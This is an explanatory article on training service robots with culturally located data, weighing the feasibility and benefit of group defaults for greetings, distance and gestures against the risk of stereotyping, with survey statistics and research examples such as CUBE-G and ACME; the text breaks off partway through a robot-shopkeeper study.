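# Training service robots on data from particular cultures: feasibility, benefits and the risk of stereotyping

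## What cultural adaptation in a service robot is

A service robot deals with people while providing a service, for example in a hotel, shop, care home or household. ISO (2021) defines the term more broadly and would include a machine that scrubs the floor of an empty warehouse, but manners matter only where there are people. Cultural adaptation means changing how a service robot behaves to fit what people in a particular place or group expect. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 service robots for professional use in 2025. Hospitality robots, which mostly guide visitors, give out information or provide a video link, were the second-largest group after transport and logistics.

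A robot at the entrance to an international conference has to greet each guest, come to a suitable distance, find the right form of address and deal with people in some order. *S.E.A.G.R* (Hussain, Bhura and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap prototype for the greeting. A sensor measures how far away the guest is, and the robot begins only when the distance is between 0.5 and 2.5 metres. A camera then reads the guest's badge, a program looks up the nationality the guest has supplied, and a table turns the nationality into a greeting: for Japan a bow and "Konnichiwa", for India a namaste, for the United States an offered handshake and "Hello", for Nigeria a nod and "Hello". If the badge matches nothing in the database, the robot nods, gives a spoken greeting and keeps a cautious distance. The guest's facial expression changes only how the robot performs the gesture. If the guest looks stressed,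 the gesture shrinks to 65% of full size.

Some tasks at the desk don't depend on local expectations. Directions to the lecture hall, for example, are right or wrong for everybody. In *The CARESSES EU-Japan project*, Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) distinguished between "what to do" and "how" to do it, and complained that robots at the time handled only the first. They illustrated the form of address with Mrs Christou, a fictional 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who has lived in Britain since she was 20. The robot greets her as Mrs Christou and then asks whether she would prefer "Kyria Maria", a respectful way to address an older woman in Cyprus.

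The queue does not fit this split as neatly, because who gets help first is part of the service itself. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, wrote test cases about such choices. In one, a ticket robot can rebook either a celebrity or an ordinary traveller, and the other faces a day's delay. For comparison, they used the Moral Machine Experiment, an online survey in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. In all the countries they ranked, people tended to favour the larger group, the younger person and the person of higher status, but the strength of these preferences varied. Even a preference shared across countries can be a poor rule for deciding whom a robot should serve first.

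Norms are shared expectations about how to behave in a situation. A cultural setting is a place, language community, institution or group in which people share a set of norms, such as a country or a hospital ward. Most experiments sort people by country, largely because nationality is easy to record. Rehm (2010), in the survey *Developing Enculturated Agents*, discusses embodied agents, which are robots or animated on-screen characters that communicate with a body as well as with words. Rehm points out that every user also belongs to a profession, an age group and perhaps a religion or a music scene, each with its own norms. He also cites an objection from another researcher, Ruttkay, that an agent never meets the average Japanese person, only a particular one, such as a fisherman from Hokkaido or a professor of informatics from Tokyo.

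Every row of the conference robot's table is a group default, meaning the behaviour an agent shows a user because of the group it assigns the user to, before it knows anything about the person. A group default becomes stereotyped behaviour only when the robot treats a guest as a typical member of the group and the group pattern is false, exaggerated or wrong for that guest. The row for Japan may be accurate about most people with Japanese passports and still be wrong for one who grew up in São Paulo. Hussain and colleagues concede that their system never asks guests how they would like a robot to greet them. They also worry that a bow or a namaste from a machine without a human shape could come across as patronising. Better data about Japan would not solve that separate problem, because someone who bows to colleagues every day may not want the gesture from such a machine.

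### Language, group and individual

People who run service robots often ask for more languages and more cultures together. *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars* (Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten people who had experience of customer-service robots in Dubai. More than 200 nationalities live and work in the United Arab Emirates. Several interviewees named multilingual speech as a key feature, and one wanted to "cater to more languages, cater to more cultures, to tourists".

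Choosing a language is a different task from choosing manners, and usually an easier one, since the guest can pick the language on a screen or just start talking, and a wrong choice is obvious at once. But knowing a guest's language is little help in choosing manners. The conference robot's table lists the same word but different gestures for American and Nigerian guests, and a robot that speaks faultless Spanish still needs other information to choose between the manners of Madrid and Mexico City.

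Adapting to a group's norms requires knowledge about the group and a decision about who belongs to it. Mistakes at this level are easy to miss, because few guests will tell a robot that it stood too close. Adapting to an individual requires a response from that person, such as an answer, a correction or a step backwards. The "Kyria Maria" exchange sensibly combines the two, since the robot uses knowledge about a group to decide what to ask Mrs Christou and then learns from her answer.

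People's individual values may matter more than their nationality. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a comparative study of caregivers, cites a finding by Marchesi and colleagues that people's own cultural values predicted the social inclusion of robots better than their nationality did. This finding is hard to apply at a reception desk, where the robot may well have a guest's nationality in the first two seconds but will hardly ever have a questionnaire about the guest's values.

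### Three ways culture gets into a robot

The oldest way is for designers to write rules. The badge table is a rule in its simplest form. *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* (2018) describes a more general version, a function that takes cultural variables and returns settings for the robot's behaviour, such as how far away it should stand. Several variables, such as nationality and net income, can affect the same setting. The function uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement like "this person likes a large distance" can be true to a degree. Anyone can read the rules and remove one, but they cover only what their designers thought of. The conference robot, for example, varies its greeting by nationality but has the same permitted distance for everyone, although preferred distances also differ between countries.

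Developers can instead train a model on recordings, adjusting its internal numbers until its output resembles what the recorded people did, so nobody has to put the norm into words. Culturally located training data are recordings, texts or judgements that come from an identified cultural setting and that developers use to train an agent for that setting. A corpus is a collection gathered and labelled for study or training. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, assembled a culturally located corpus for robots that move through crowds, with 29 hours of data from human-controlled robots and 43.5 hours of pedestrians filmed from above, at eight sites in five countries. For pairs of walkers who came within four metres of each other, they noted which side the other person was on at the closest point. People in Germany and the United States overwhelmingly passed on the right, while those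 in Japan and Singapore tended to pass on the left, though less clearly so in narrow corridors. A robot trained on these walkers' movements can learn which side to pass on.

The third source is a general model that learned norms from its training text. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text, and developers now use such models to choose a robot's words and sometimes its actions. No one selected that writing to represent the hotel's guests. Ng and Kasneci start from earlier findings that language models reproduce the moral outlook of the groups that dominate their training data and its labelling.

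One robot can combine these sources. *Tourist Guidance Robot Based on HyperCLOVA* (2022) describes a Japanese guide robot that gives a programmed bow and a fixed conventional greeting, then asks a scripted question about the customer's job. The language model HyperCLOVA generates the follow-up question. The bow is an explicit cultural rule. The idea that a question about work relaxes a stranger is also an assumption about manners, though it looks like ordinary dialogue design. The norms of politeness in HyperCLOVA's questions come from its training text and the short instructions its developers gave it. The source of a norm affects how hard it is to change. A designer can edit the bow quickly, but changing a habit learned from recordings may require new recordings and retraining.

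### Norms that nobody meant to include

A robot's behavior can therefore reflect a particular culture even if its makers never thought about culture. If all its training data come from one place, it will behave as people do there, and most datasets do come from one place. Marpally and colleagues list 18 earlier collections of pedestrian movement, of which 17 cover a single country and one covers two. A delivery robot trained on data from an American corridor will keep right in Singapore, and its developers may regard this as the normal way to move through a corridor.

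Written rules can do the same. Rehm describes an on-screen helper from 2000, a cartoon dog that Isbister and colleagues placed in video chats between American and Japanese students. When the conversation fell silent for long enough, the dog suggested a new topic. The designers had used questionnaires in both countries to choose topics that counted as safe in both. The helper worked as intended for the American students but had nearly the opposite effect on the Japanese students. Rehm suspects that the problem was the rule for when the dog stepped in. A pause that an American finds awkward may be unremarkable in a Japanese conversation, so the dog may have been interrupting. This explanation was proposed after the fact, and the chats were in English, which could also have put the Japanese students at a disadvantage. But it is plausible, and if it is right, the error was in a part of the program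 that nobody had thought of as cultural.

Data from one place also reflect factors other than local norms. One of the two Japanese sites in ACME is a science museum, where visitors linger in front of exhibits, and seven of the eight sites are university campuses. At the Japanese sites, operators walked alongside suitcase-shaped robots and said "Excuse me" far less often than remote operators in Singapore and Spain made their robots say it. Marpally and colleagues attribute this difference to how the robots were operated. A model given only the label "Japan" cannot distinguish this effect from a cultural norm, and could learn that robots in Japan speak less.

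### From on-screen agents to language models

Much of the early work used characters on screens, which were cheaper than robots and easier to alter. After the work on the cartoon dog, a German-Japanese group that included Rehm modelled on-screen agents on video recordings of people in the two countries. Researchers then applied similar methods to robots. Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017), in *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots*, describe a greeting system that took its gestures and words from video and text, used social-science literature to estimate which greeting went with which background, and revised the estimates from a questionnaire after each meeting. Their own project, CARESSES, began in 2017 as a joint effort of the European Union and Japan to build a care robot for older people. The robot is meant to start from a guess about the person's group and refine it with the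 person's preferences.

Language models then changed where the norms come from. In the 2022 guide robot, written rules still fixed the greeting and the opening question, and the model worked alongside them. By 2026, Ng and Kasneci were testing four language models as the part of a robot that decides whom to assist first. Older methods are still in use, such as the badge table, which also dates from 2026.

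### Feasibility, benefit and fairness

Cultural adaptation is feasible only if developers can build a robot that performs gestures such as bowing and record the right people in the right setting. They must also be able to show that the model learned a norm people currently follow rather than an outdated picture of the culture.

The benefit of cultural adaptation is hard to establish. Hussain and colleagues ran no user study, and they themselves raise an obvious objection, that human staff mostly open with a standard "Hello, how can I help you?" and adapt once the customer has said something. They answer that a robot reads people badly after the greeting and so needs a better opening. But a robot that cannot notice discomfort also cannot recover from a wrong bow. Even a greeting that most guests prefer can be the worse default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 guests from one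 country like a bow a little better than a nod and gain 1 point of comfort each, while the other 30 find it embarrassing and lose 3 points each. The bow then adds 70 points and removes 90, so the nod would be the better default.

Fairness depends first on who those 30 are. They are more likely to be emigrants, members of minorities and people whose habits have moved away from those of their parents than a random group that changes each time. The same person may therefore get the wrong greeting at every desk that uses the same table, whereas random errors would spread the harm thinly across many people. A wrong greeting causes some embarrassment, but when the default decides who gets help first, an error can mean a missed connection or a long wait for care.

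## Choosing which behaviours to adapt and for which group

A group default can help only if the groups want different things. The evidence that they do varies greatly by behaviour and is strongest for conversational distance. *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries. Participants looked at a drawing of two human figures above a scale from 0 to 220 cm, imagined being one of them and marked how close the other could come for a comfortable conversation. They each answered for a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person.

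National averages for the distance people prefer to keep from strangers ranged from about 80 cm in Argentina to about 140 cm in Romania, with England near the middle at about a metre, as Jarrett (2017) reports in *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world*. A robot that kept a metre from everybody would stand 20 cm further than necessary from the average Argentinian and 40 cm too close to the average Romanian. The Romanian figure may be less reliable, because it comes from only 56 people, the smallest national sample, and the most extreme of 42 averages usually owes something to chance. The participants also only marked a line on paper, and Sorokowska and colleagues acknowledge that people may choose differently in a real encounter.

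In 1966 the anthropologist Edward Hall proposed a simpler division, in which people in Southern European, Latin American and Arab countries stand close and touch often, while North Americans, Northern Europeans and Asians keep apart. The MIT Press Reader's *Proxemics 101* still describes people in the Middle East as standing closer than Americans do. The survey fits this division badly. Saudi Arabia had the third-largest distance from strangers of all 42 countries. MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) ranks Turkey just behind it, Austria among the five closest, and the United States and Germany 13th and 14th closest.

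The distance people in a country prefer also depends on who is approaching. National averages for strangers correlated fairly well with those for acquaintances (0.69), but much less with those for close people (0.38). Romanians kept the greatest distance from strangers but one of the smallest, about 50 cm, from people close to them. A distance that suits a robot at a reception desk may therefore be wrong for a care robot that has lived with someone for a year.

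Preferences can also change quickly. In *COVID-19 and Social Distancing*, Croy and colleagues compared a survey from two years before the pandemic with one from May and June 2021 and found that preferred distances had grown by 54% worldwide. A preferred distance of 100 cm would grow by 54 cm, which is nearly the difference between Argentina and Romania in preferred distance. Some of the increase may have faded since, but a designer who copies a table of distances should at least check its date.

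Touch also varies between countries, but many of the measurements concern partners, friends and children, so they are little help in designing a robot that meets strangers. Designers also cannot infer how much people touch from how far apart they prefer to stand. In the same pandemic comparison, people reported more touching than before even though they wanted to stand further apart, so a single setting for "closeness" would have got one of the two wrong.

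Greetings, gestures, forms of address and topics of talk are harder to put on a scale. A robot can stand halfway between 80 and 140 cm, but no greeting is halfway between a bow and a handshake, so a shared default has to be a third greeting, such as the nod that the conference robot uses for guests it can't identify. Gestures can at least be compared using video, as Rehm's group did with Germans and Japanese. The language often requires a choice of formality; in German, a robot has to use either the formal or the familiar word for "you". For topics, a designer can keep to those that are safe in every group, as with the cartoon dog. This is the neatest solution where it is available, because the agent doesn't have to guess about the user.

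### From a national score to a distance

Few designers have a survey for every behaviour, and many use general descriptions of countries instead. The best-known descriptions come from Geert Hofstede, whose first study compared employees in the national subsidiaries of one large international company. His framework now gives countries scores from 0 to 100 on six dimensions. A high score on individualism means that people look after themselves and their immediate families, while a low score, such as Guatemala's 6 or Ecuador's 8, means that they can count on relatives or other members of their group to look after them.

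*A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* turns a country's individualism score into a distance, based on a claim in the literature that people in individualist countries tend to stand further apart. A program sorts the scores of 110 countries into a low and a high cluster, which overlap so that each score belongs partly to both. The distance is "close" if the score is low and "far" if it is high. The designers drew "close" and "far" as overlapping shapes on a range from 45 to 120 cm. For each country, the system applies each rule as strongly as its condition holds, combines the resulting shapes and takes the centre of their joint area. A score of 38, the average for Arab countries, gives 69.9 cm, and Germany's score of 67 gives 100.7 cm.

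The framework's designers compared these outputs with a 2013 experiment in which people placed a small humanoid robot where they thought it should stand for a conversation. German participants put it about 85 cm away and Arab participants about 65 cm. The system also gives Germans the larger distance, but the difference between the two groups is about 31 cm, compared with 20 cm in the experiment.

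The large survey is a harder test, and there the order is reversed, with Saudi Arabians wanting more distance from a stranger than Germans did. Saudi Arabia is only one Arab country, and people may treat a small robot differently from an unknown adult, so both results could be right. But Sorokowska and colleagues also tested whether collectivism predicted distance, using an index of how strongly people in a country favour their own group, and found no effect. Their index isn't Hofstede's, so this does not refute the rule outright. Climate did predict distance from strangers, with each extra degree of average annual temperature going with about 0.8 cm less. On this evidence, a designer would do better to use average temperature than individualism scores.

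A second version of the system adds gender, on the assumption that men keep larger distances than women. It gives 63.6 cm for an Arab woman and 87.5 cm for an Arab man, a difference of 24 cm. In the survey, however, women wanted more distance from strangers than men did, by under 4 cm. The 24 cm is not based on a measurement. The designers took from the literature only that men "tend to" keep larger distances, and the number depends on where they set the boundaries of "close", "medium" and "far". Fuzzy logic is good at turning a vague statement into a smooth function, but the decimals in its output can make a guess look as if it had been measured.

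The framework classes Hofstede's dimensions as ordinal, which means the scores can rank countries but not show how far apart they are. Yet its clustering method relies on the distances between scores.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

National averages can differ reliably even when most of the variation is among people in the same country. Statisticians separate the two by splitting the total variance (the average squared distance from the overall mean) into differences between national averages and differences between people and their own national average. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values was within countries.

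Other estimates are even lower. Taras and colleagues note that Hofstede himself found that country accounted for 4.2% of the variation in survey answers, and that Gerhart and Fang, re-analysing his data, put the share between 1% and 7%. The estimates probably differ partly because some analyses used each person's answers to single questions, which are noisier than scores built from several. Hofstede replied to critics that his scores describe nations and are unsuitable for individuals. By that standard, it would be a misuse of the scores to have a robot decide where to stand by looking up a guest's nationality.

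Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on Hofstede's questionnaire. They used three datasets: students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people), and representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359) and from 62 countries (84,887). People in different countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values were important. Only values to do with conformity seemed likely to be part of a shared national culture. In Schwartz's theory these include politeness and obedience, so nationality may be a somewhat better guide to formality than to other aspects of behaviour. However, Fischer and Schwartz did not test manners.

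This gap between values and manners limits the use of all these figures. People who disagree about personal freedom may still all walk on the same side of a corridor, and country or city could account for most of the variation in a convention like that. The 80% figure is a good reason to doubt a robot that derives its behaviour from national values, but designers need measurements of distance to know how much people within one country differ in the distance they want.

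### Nation, language, region, institution or household

Robotics researchers have mostly defined cultural groups by nation. *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020) reviewed two decades of experiments on culture and social robots. All 50 studies in that review took culture to mean national culture, according to *Redefining culture in cultural robotics* (Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri, 2022).

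Ornelas and colleagues object that grouping people by nationality hides subcultures. Americans commonly shake hands, but some add an embrace or a pat on the shoulder, and national data don't show which groups do this. They also describe someone who grows up in Los Angeles with one parent from Vancouver and another from Oaxaca in Mexico. This person fits no single national category. National differences can also reflect factors unrelated to manners. If people in one country distrust robots more than people in another, the reason may be fear for their jobs in a weak economy.

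Ornelas and colleagues object on ethical grounds that a table of nationalities leaves some people out. A stateless person has no nationality to look up, and a refugee may not want to be treated according to the one on file. Such people, they write, become "culture-less" to the robot. At the conference desk, the robot would give them the fallback nod and everyone else a greeting chosen for their nationality. The harm there is slight, but it would be worse in an immigration office, one of the places where Ornelas and colleagues expect such robots to work, because many visitors would get the fallback and how the robot treated them would depend on the office's own decisions about their status.

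Smaller geographical units help a little. Researchers have produced separate scores for the German, French and Italian regions of Switzerland and for English-speaking and French-speaking Canada, which are defined partly by language. Taras and colleagues argue that such studies often fail to report how much people differ within each region, so regional scores may have the same flaw as national ones. Some borders were never cultural boundaries. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. Taras and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions and social classes.

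Institutions look more promising than nations as groups for a service robot to adapt to. BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* summarises Hofstede's research as showing that nations differ mostly in values, whereas organisations differ mostly in practices, such as symbols and rituals. A robot's greeting is a practice, so the organisation where the robot works may matter more than its users' nationality. The evidence is thin, since the study of organisations covered only Denmark and the Netherlands, which are unlikely to differ much in their rituals anyway. *How much does national culture constrain organizational culture* reports that, in one set of American data, the organisation explained more of the variation in values than the industry did.

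Adapting a robot to its institution has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on these studies, which is that visitors don't have to be sorted by culture. The hospital where a robot works is already known, so the robot can treat every visitor in that hospital's usual way. But that way may suit the staff and regular visitors better than someone who has just arrived in the country.

A household is smaller still, and its members may disagree, for example when grandparents want to be addressed formally and their grandchildren find it ridiculous. No survey covers a single family's manners, so the robot's first settings have to come from elsewhere. But the robot meets the same few people every day and can soon replace those settings with what it learns about each of them.

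### Letting manners emerge

Ornelas and colleagues would give up the table altogether. They define culture as something that emerges from interaction, roughly as the shape of a flock emerges from the flight of many birds without a leader. Their example is two people who meet in a narrow corridor. An Australian may move to the left and a Mexican to the right, so that they block each other. They try again, using what they learned from the failed attempt. On this account, a community's culture comes from many such repeated attempts, and a robot should take part in them instead of following a list of rules. The idea has roots in earlier criticism of the field. In 2010 Selma Šabanović questioned the assumption that society merely receives the robots that engineers design, and designing robots together with their future users became common in cultural robotics.

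Ornelas and colleagues apply their idea to a robot that lends books in a library in Umeå, in northern Sweden. The robot would detect what each situation allows, such as whether two heavy books need both arms, track how the other person moves, and adjust after every handover. It would not assume that borrowers are Swedish, whereas a designer working from a national stereotype might make it hand over each book from as far away as possible because Swedes are supposedly unsociable. Ten such robots in different parts of one town would probably each develop different habits. People may also greet a robot differently from how they greet each other, which this approach allows for but recordings of human greetings could not reveal.

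It is less clear what an engineer should build now. Ornelas and colleagues leave open which learning methods would work, and they concede that the number of combinations of actions and movements to learn from could be huge. The robot also needs a starting distance from the person when it hands over its first book, and that distance is a default even if nobody chose it deliberately.

Learning from interaction also works better for some behaviours than for others. A handover gives quick, clear feedback because the person either takes the book or it falls, whereas someone who dislikes a robot's form of address may give no sign. If the robot adjusts to the average of its borrowers, it will pick up the majority's habits, and a refugee who comes in once a month will still be treated according to a group default, even though nobody specified it.

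A designer can still use much of the proposal. The robot could start with one default for the whole library, adjust it within fixed limits as it gains experience there, and respond at once when a particular borrower steps back. This is more modest than what Ornelas and colleagues want, but an engineer can build it with ordinary sensors. Mansouri now co-leads a research network on the subject, and the University of Birmingham's *Critical Cultural Robotics Network* likewise describes the aim as "satisficing solutions", meaning good enough ones, since there is no single right answer.

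### When a group default is worth having

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot serves two groups of equal size. One group prefers a distance of 90 cm on average and the other 100 cm, and preferences vary within each group with a standard deviation of 25 cm. If the robot keeps 95 cm from everybody, its mean squared error (the average squared difference between its distance and the preferred one) is 25² + 5² = 650. If it knows each person's group and uses that group's average, the error is 25² = 625, about 4% less. The typical difference from a person's preferred distance shrinks from 25.5 cm to 25 cm, which hardly anybody would notice.

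The same calculation works for any gap. A single shared default is half the gap away from each group's average preference, so the mean squared error is the variance within the groups plus the square of half the gap. In the table, the standard deviation stays at 25 cm and only the gap changes. For the last column, preferences are assumed to follow a bell curve.

| Gap between group averages (invented) | Error with one shared default | Error with group defaults | Reduction | People better served by the group default |
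|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 650 | 625 | 4% | 54% |
| 25 cm | 781 | 625 | 20% | 60% |
| 30 cm | 850 | 625 | 26% | 62% |
| 50 cm | 1,250 | 625 | 50% | 69% |

The reduction equals the share of variation that lies between groups, so the published figures for cultural values can be placed in the table. The 20% share that Taras and colleagues found corresponds to a gap of one standard deviation, and Hofstede's 4.2% corresponds to a gap of about 10 cm. Even with a gap of 30 cm, the shared default would have been closer than the group default to the right setting for 38% of people.

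These figures assume that the robot always gets the group right. When it gets the group wrong, it misses by the whole gap, rather than the half it would miss by with a shared default, so the squared error is four times as large. Group defaults therefore do worse than a shared default if the robot misclassifies more than a quarter of people, however large the gap is. A designer who wants to guess people's origins from their faces or accents would have to be wrong about fewer than a quarter of them for the adaptation to help, apart from how people feel about being sorted that way.

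An overall average can also hide a large benefit to a small group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of guests prefer 90 cm on average and 10% prefer 120 cm. The best shared default is 93 cm. Using separate defaults instead cuts the error by about 11% overall, but by 54% for the smaller group. A designer who looks only at the overall figure would drop an adaptation that matters a good deal to one guest in ten.

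Squared error penalises a robot equally for standing too far away or too close by the same amount, but most people probably mind crowding more. This is a reason to set a somewhat larger distance for everybody. The larger distance also makes a shared default safer, because anyone who wants the robot nearer can step forward.

A group default is useful when the gap between groups is large compared with the variation within them and the robot can identify the group without guessing. The side on which to pass people in a corridor often meets both conditions, since the relevant group is everyone in the building. For conversational distance, it is usually better to start with one default for each site and add separate values only where local measurements show a gap between groups of about one standard deviation or more, or show that the shared value suits a smaller group badly. Where asking takes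 only a few seconds, as with language or form of address, the robot should ask.

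## Recording how people behave where the robot will work

Designers who want data on how local people behave usually have to collect it themselves. They recruit people, film them in the kind of encounter the robot will have, and have annotators label details such as who speaks and how large each gesture is. They then look for patterns in the labels and turn these into rules or probabilities for the robot. Using clips from online talks is cheaper, but people behave differently on a stage than at a reception desk.

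### German and Japanese first meetings

The German-Japanese group that included Rehm followed this procedure in the CUBE-G project. Rehm, Nakano and colleagues (2009, *From observation to simulation*) chose three situations they expected to find in any country: meeting someone for the first time, negotiating, and talking to a person of higher status. They filmed 21 people in Germany and 26 in Japan, about half of them women, for around 25 minutes each. The other person in every conversation was an actor with a script, so all participants in a country faced much the same partner. Participants also filled in a personality questionnaire, which let the researchers check whether one group simply had more extroverts.

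Nakano and Rehm (2009) explain in *Multimodal Corpus Analysis as a Method for Ensuring Cultural Usability* that the recordings in Germany and Japan followed one protocol for recruitment, timing, equipment and the layout of the recording area. A German and a Japanese annotator may disagree about what counts as a large gesture, so a shared manual defined size by the angle between the upper and lower arm. The posture codes required even less judgement because they recorded visible contact, such as whether a hand touched the elbow.

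The table shows some results from the first meetings, which lasted about five minutes. The pause and overlap figures come from *Culture-related differences in aspects of behavior for virtual characters* (Endrass, André and colleagues, 2011), and the rest come from Rehm and colleagues.

| Behaviour in first meetings | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures per minute | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Self-touching movements per minute | 0.92 | 1.60 |
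| Speed of gestures (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Space used by gestures (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Changes of arm posture per conversation | 40 | 23 |
| Pauses of more than two seconds per conversation | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| Overlaps in speech per minute | 6 | 9 |

Rehm and colleagues found that the German and Japanese participants gestured about equally often but in different ways. The researchers had expected more gestures from the Germans, because earlier writers associated gesturing with individualist countries. The Japanese participants mostly moved only their forearms and often held a gesture after completing it, in one case for 11 seconds. The Germans tended to fold their arms or put their hands in their pockets, while the Japanese joined their hands, held one wrist or touched their faces.

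Nakano and Rehm's early figures, from eight people per country, were quite different. In that sample, the Germans gestured more than three times as often, and the Japanese gestures were larger (4.0 against 3.0 on the seven-point scale). In the fuller analysis, the difference in frequency almost disappeared and the difference in size reversed. A designer relying on the early sample would have given a Japanese agent few but large gestures. The posture figures still come from only eight German and nine Japanese conversations, and the difference in arm movements is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

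Another difficulty is that only one actor and one actress played the partner in the first meetings in each country. Japanese men's gestures were 43% shorter when they talked to the actress. With only one actress, it is impossible to tell from the recordings whether Japanese men behave this way towards women in general or whether these men were responding to her in particular.

### From counts to probabilities

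CUBE-G used a Bayesian network, a model that gives the probability of each effect when its causes are present. The network linked a country to the five cultural dimensions Hofstede had defined by then, each set to high or low. It then linked those dimensions to behaviours such as gesture speed or speech volume, each with a probability of being high, medium or low. For one cultural profile, the network gave a 70% chance of a loud voice, 29% of a medium one and 1% of a soft one, so the agents spoke loudly.

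To choose postures, a program combined these probabilities with scores from the recordings. The scores for putting a hand to the face were 4.19 for space, 4.4 for power, 2.725 for frequency and 1.01 for duration. The program multiplied each score by the matching probability from the network (0.5183, 0.507, 0.58 and 0.56), added the results and multiplied the sum by ten. The total, 65.49, was above the threshold for Japan, so a Japanese agent could use the posture.

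The network can also work in reverse, using behaviour to guess the user's country. In a demonstration, the user waved a game controller and a group of animated characters adapted to the movement. When the movements were small, slow and weak, the program inferred that the user was Swedish. When they were large and slow, the likely countries were China and the United States. China was slightly more probable, so the characters behaved in the way the model classed as Chinese.

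The project recorded people in Germany and Japan but nobody in Sweden, China or the United States. The network's guesses for those three countries therefore depend on its layer of Hofstede's dimensions, and two countries are too few to calibrate that layer. Germany and Japan differ on all five dimensions, so the recordings cannot show which dimension, if any, goes with slow gestures. The designers took the values for loudness and the distance between people from a book of training exercises, not from the recordings. The book describes invented cultures, each at the extreme of one dimension. Rehm points out that such rules can conflict. Japan's acceptance of hierarchy implies that people stand further apart, but its collectivism implies that they stand closer together.

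Lugrin, Frommel and André, in *Modeling and Evaluating a Bayesian Network of Culture-dependent Behaviors*, later rebuilt the network from the same recordings. They used theory to decide which variables could influence which, and the recordings to set most of the probabilities. Since there was no theory of how folded arms relate to individualism, they linked postures and types of gesture directly to the country. They also added the topic and the kind of utterance, such as a question or an answer. Including the topic, and not just the country, allowed them to find that people in both countries gestured more when they talked about topics that were unusual there, which for the Japanese meant themselves and for the Germans their immediate surroundings.

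Lugrin and colleagues divided the conversations into 2,155 short stretches of speech, trained the network on nine tenths of them and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. The network predicted the type of gesture correctly in 88% of cases. However, people gestured in only 11% of the stretches, so a program that always predicted "no gesture" would have scored 89%. When someone gestured, the network predicted the right type 34% of the time, which Lugrin and colleagues judged no better than chance.

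The network did much better on postures. When someone adopted one of the listed postures, it identified the posture correctly 61% of the time, but less than 2% of the time when the researchers swapped the country labels. The Germans and Japanese in these recordings evidently stood very differently. But the test held out utterances rather than people, so someone who kept their arms folded through ten utterances may have contributed nine to training and one to the test. The network cannot memorise individuals because its input doesn't identify the speaker, but it would probably do worse on people who weren't in the training data.

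Endrass and colleagues found only limited evidence that viewers prefer behaviour from their own culture. They showed pairs of short videos to 15 German and 17 Japanese viewers. In each pair, two characters held the same conversation, once with German and once with Japanese behaviour, and the videos differed in one of six aspects, such as pauses or the size of gestures. The Germans significantly preferred the German version for overlapping speech and for the size of gestures (their test statistics correspond to 13 of 15 people in both cases). The Japanese significantly preferred their own version only for posture (13 of 17), and they leaned towards the German version for pauses and overlaps. None of the three significant results would remain significant after a strict correction for running twelve tests.

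### The developer's own background

The Japanese viewers may have leaned towards German pauses because of a mistake in the design. The characters spoke a nonsense language so that the words would not influence the viewers. Removing the meaning seemed harmless because Germans find a long pause awkward whatever anyone has said. The Japanese partners explained afterwards that in Japanese, whether a pause or an overlap is acceptable depends on what is said. Without that information, viewers may have picked the version with fewer pauses and overlaps to be safe. Endrass and colleagues admit that their own cultural expectations interfered, despite frequent discussions between the two teams.

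Of the pitfalls Rehm lists for developers, the influence of their own cultural background deserves the most attention. The others are choosing a usable definition of culture, allowing for people who belong to several groups or follow a norm only loosely, deciding which parts of an agent culture should affect, finding reliable data, separating culture from mood and personality, and judging whether the adaptation worked. A developer's background can affect all of these choices, and its influence is hard to notice because one's own habits seem natural. For example, researchers who study conversation in Germany may take orderly turns with little overlap as the basic form and then build an agent that treats overlap as an error, although people in other places talk over each other to show interest.

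Rehm recommends having developers from every target culture, or at least discussing design choices as often as possible with someone from that culture. The nonsense language shows that a mixed team is not enough unless someone asks the specific question, in this case whether a pause means the same without words. This is easiest to ask before recording or testing begins. A trial with a few local people, who explain afterwards what seemed odd, would be an easy way to find such questions.

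Developers can also use this bias. Rehm describes experiments by Koda and colleagues in which designers from Japan, the United States, France and Britain drew facial expressions for on-screen characters. Viewers tended to recognise the expressions more easily when the designer came from their own country. A hotel in Osaka that wants local guests to recognise its robot's smile could therefore start with a local designer, without first defining what makes a smile look Japanese.

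### A robot shopkeeper trained on role-play

The CUBE-G researchers decided in advance which behaviours to count, whereas Liu (2017), in *Data-Driven HRI*, let a program find the typical actions. Liu set up a shop in a laboratory in Japan, with three cameras on display. Four people from the lab played the shopkeeper and ten played customers, in 178 visits. Some customers wanted a particular feature, some were curious about several cameras and some only wanted to browse. Sensors on the ceiling tracked everyone's position, and phones turned their speech into text.

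In a sample of 400 sentences, the speech recognition software got 53% right, made small mistakes in 30% and produced nonsense for 17%. The program converted each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar wording. It used these lists to sort the shopkeepers' sentences into 166 clusters. From each cluster it kept the sentence most like the others, because the same random recognition error is unlikely to occur in many sentences.

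It simplified movement in the same way, by grouping the places where people stopped and the paths they walked. It then used three standard arrangements: customer and shopkeeper face to face, both at a camera, or the shopkeeper waiting at the counter. Each shopkeeper action was a sentence cluster, a target arrangement or both, and the recordings contained 467 different combinations.

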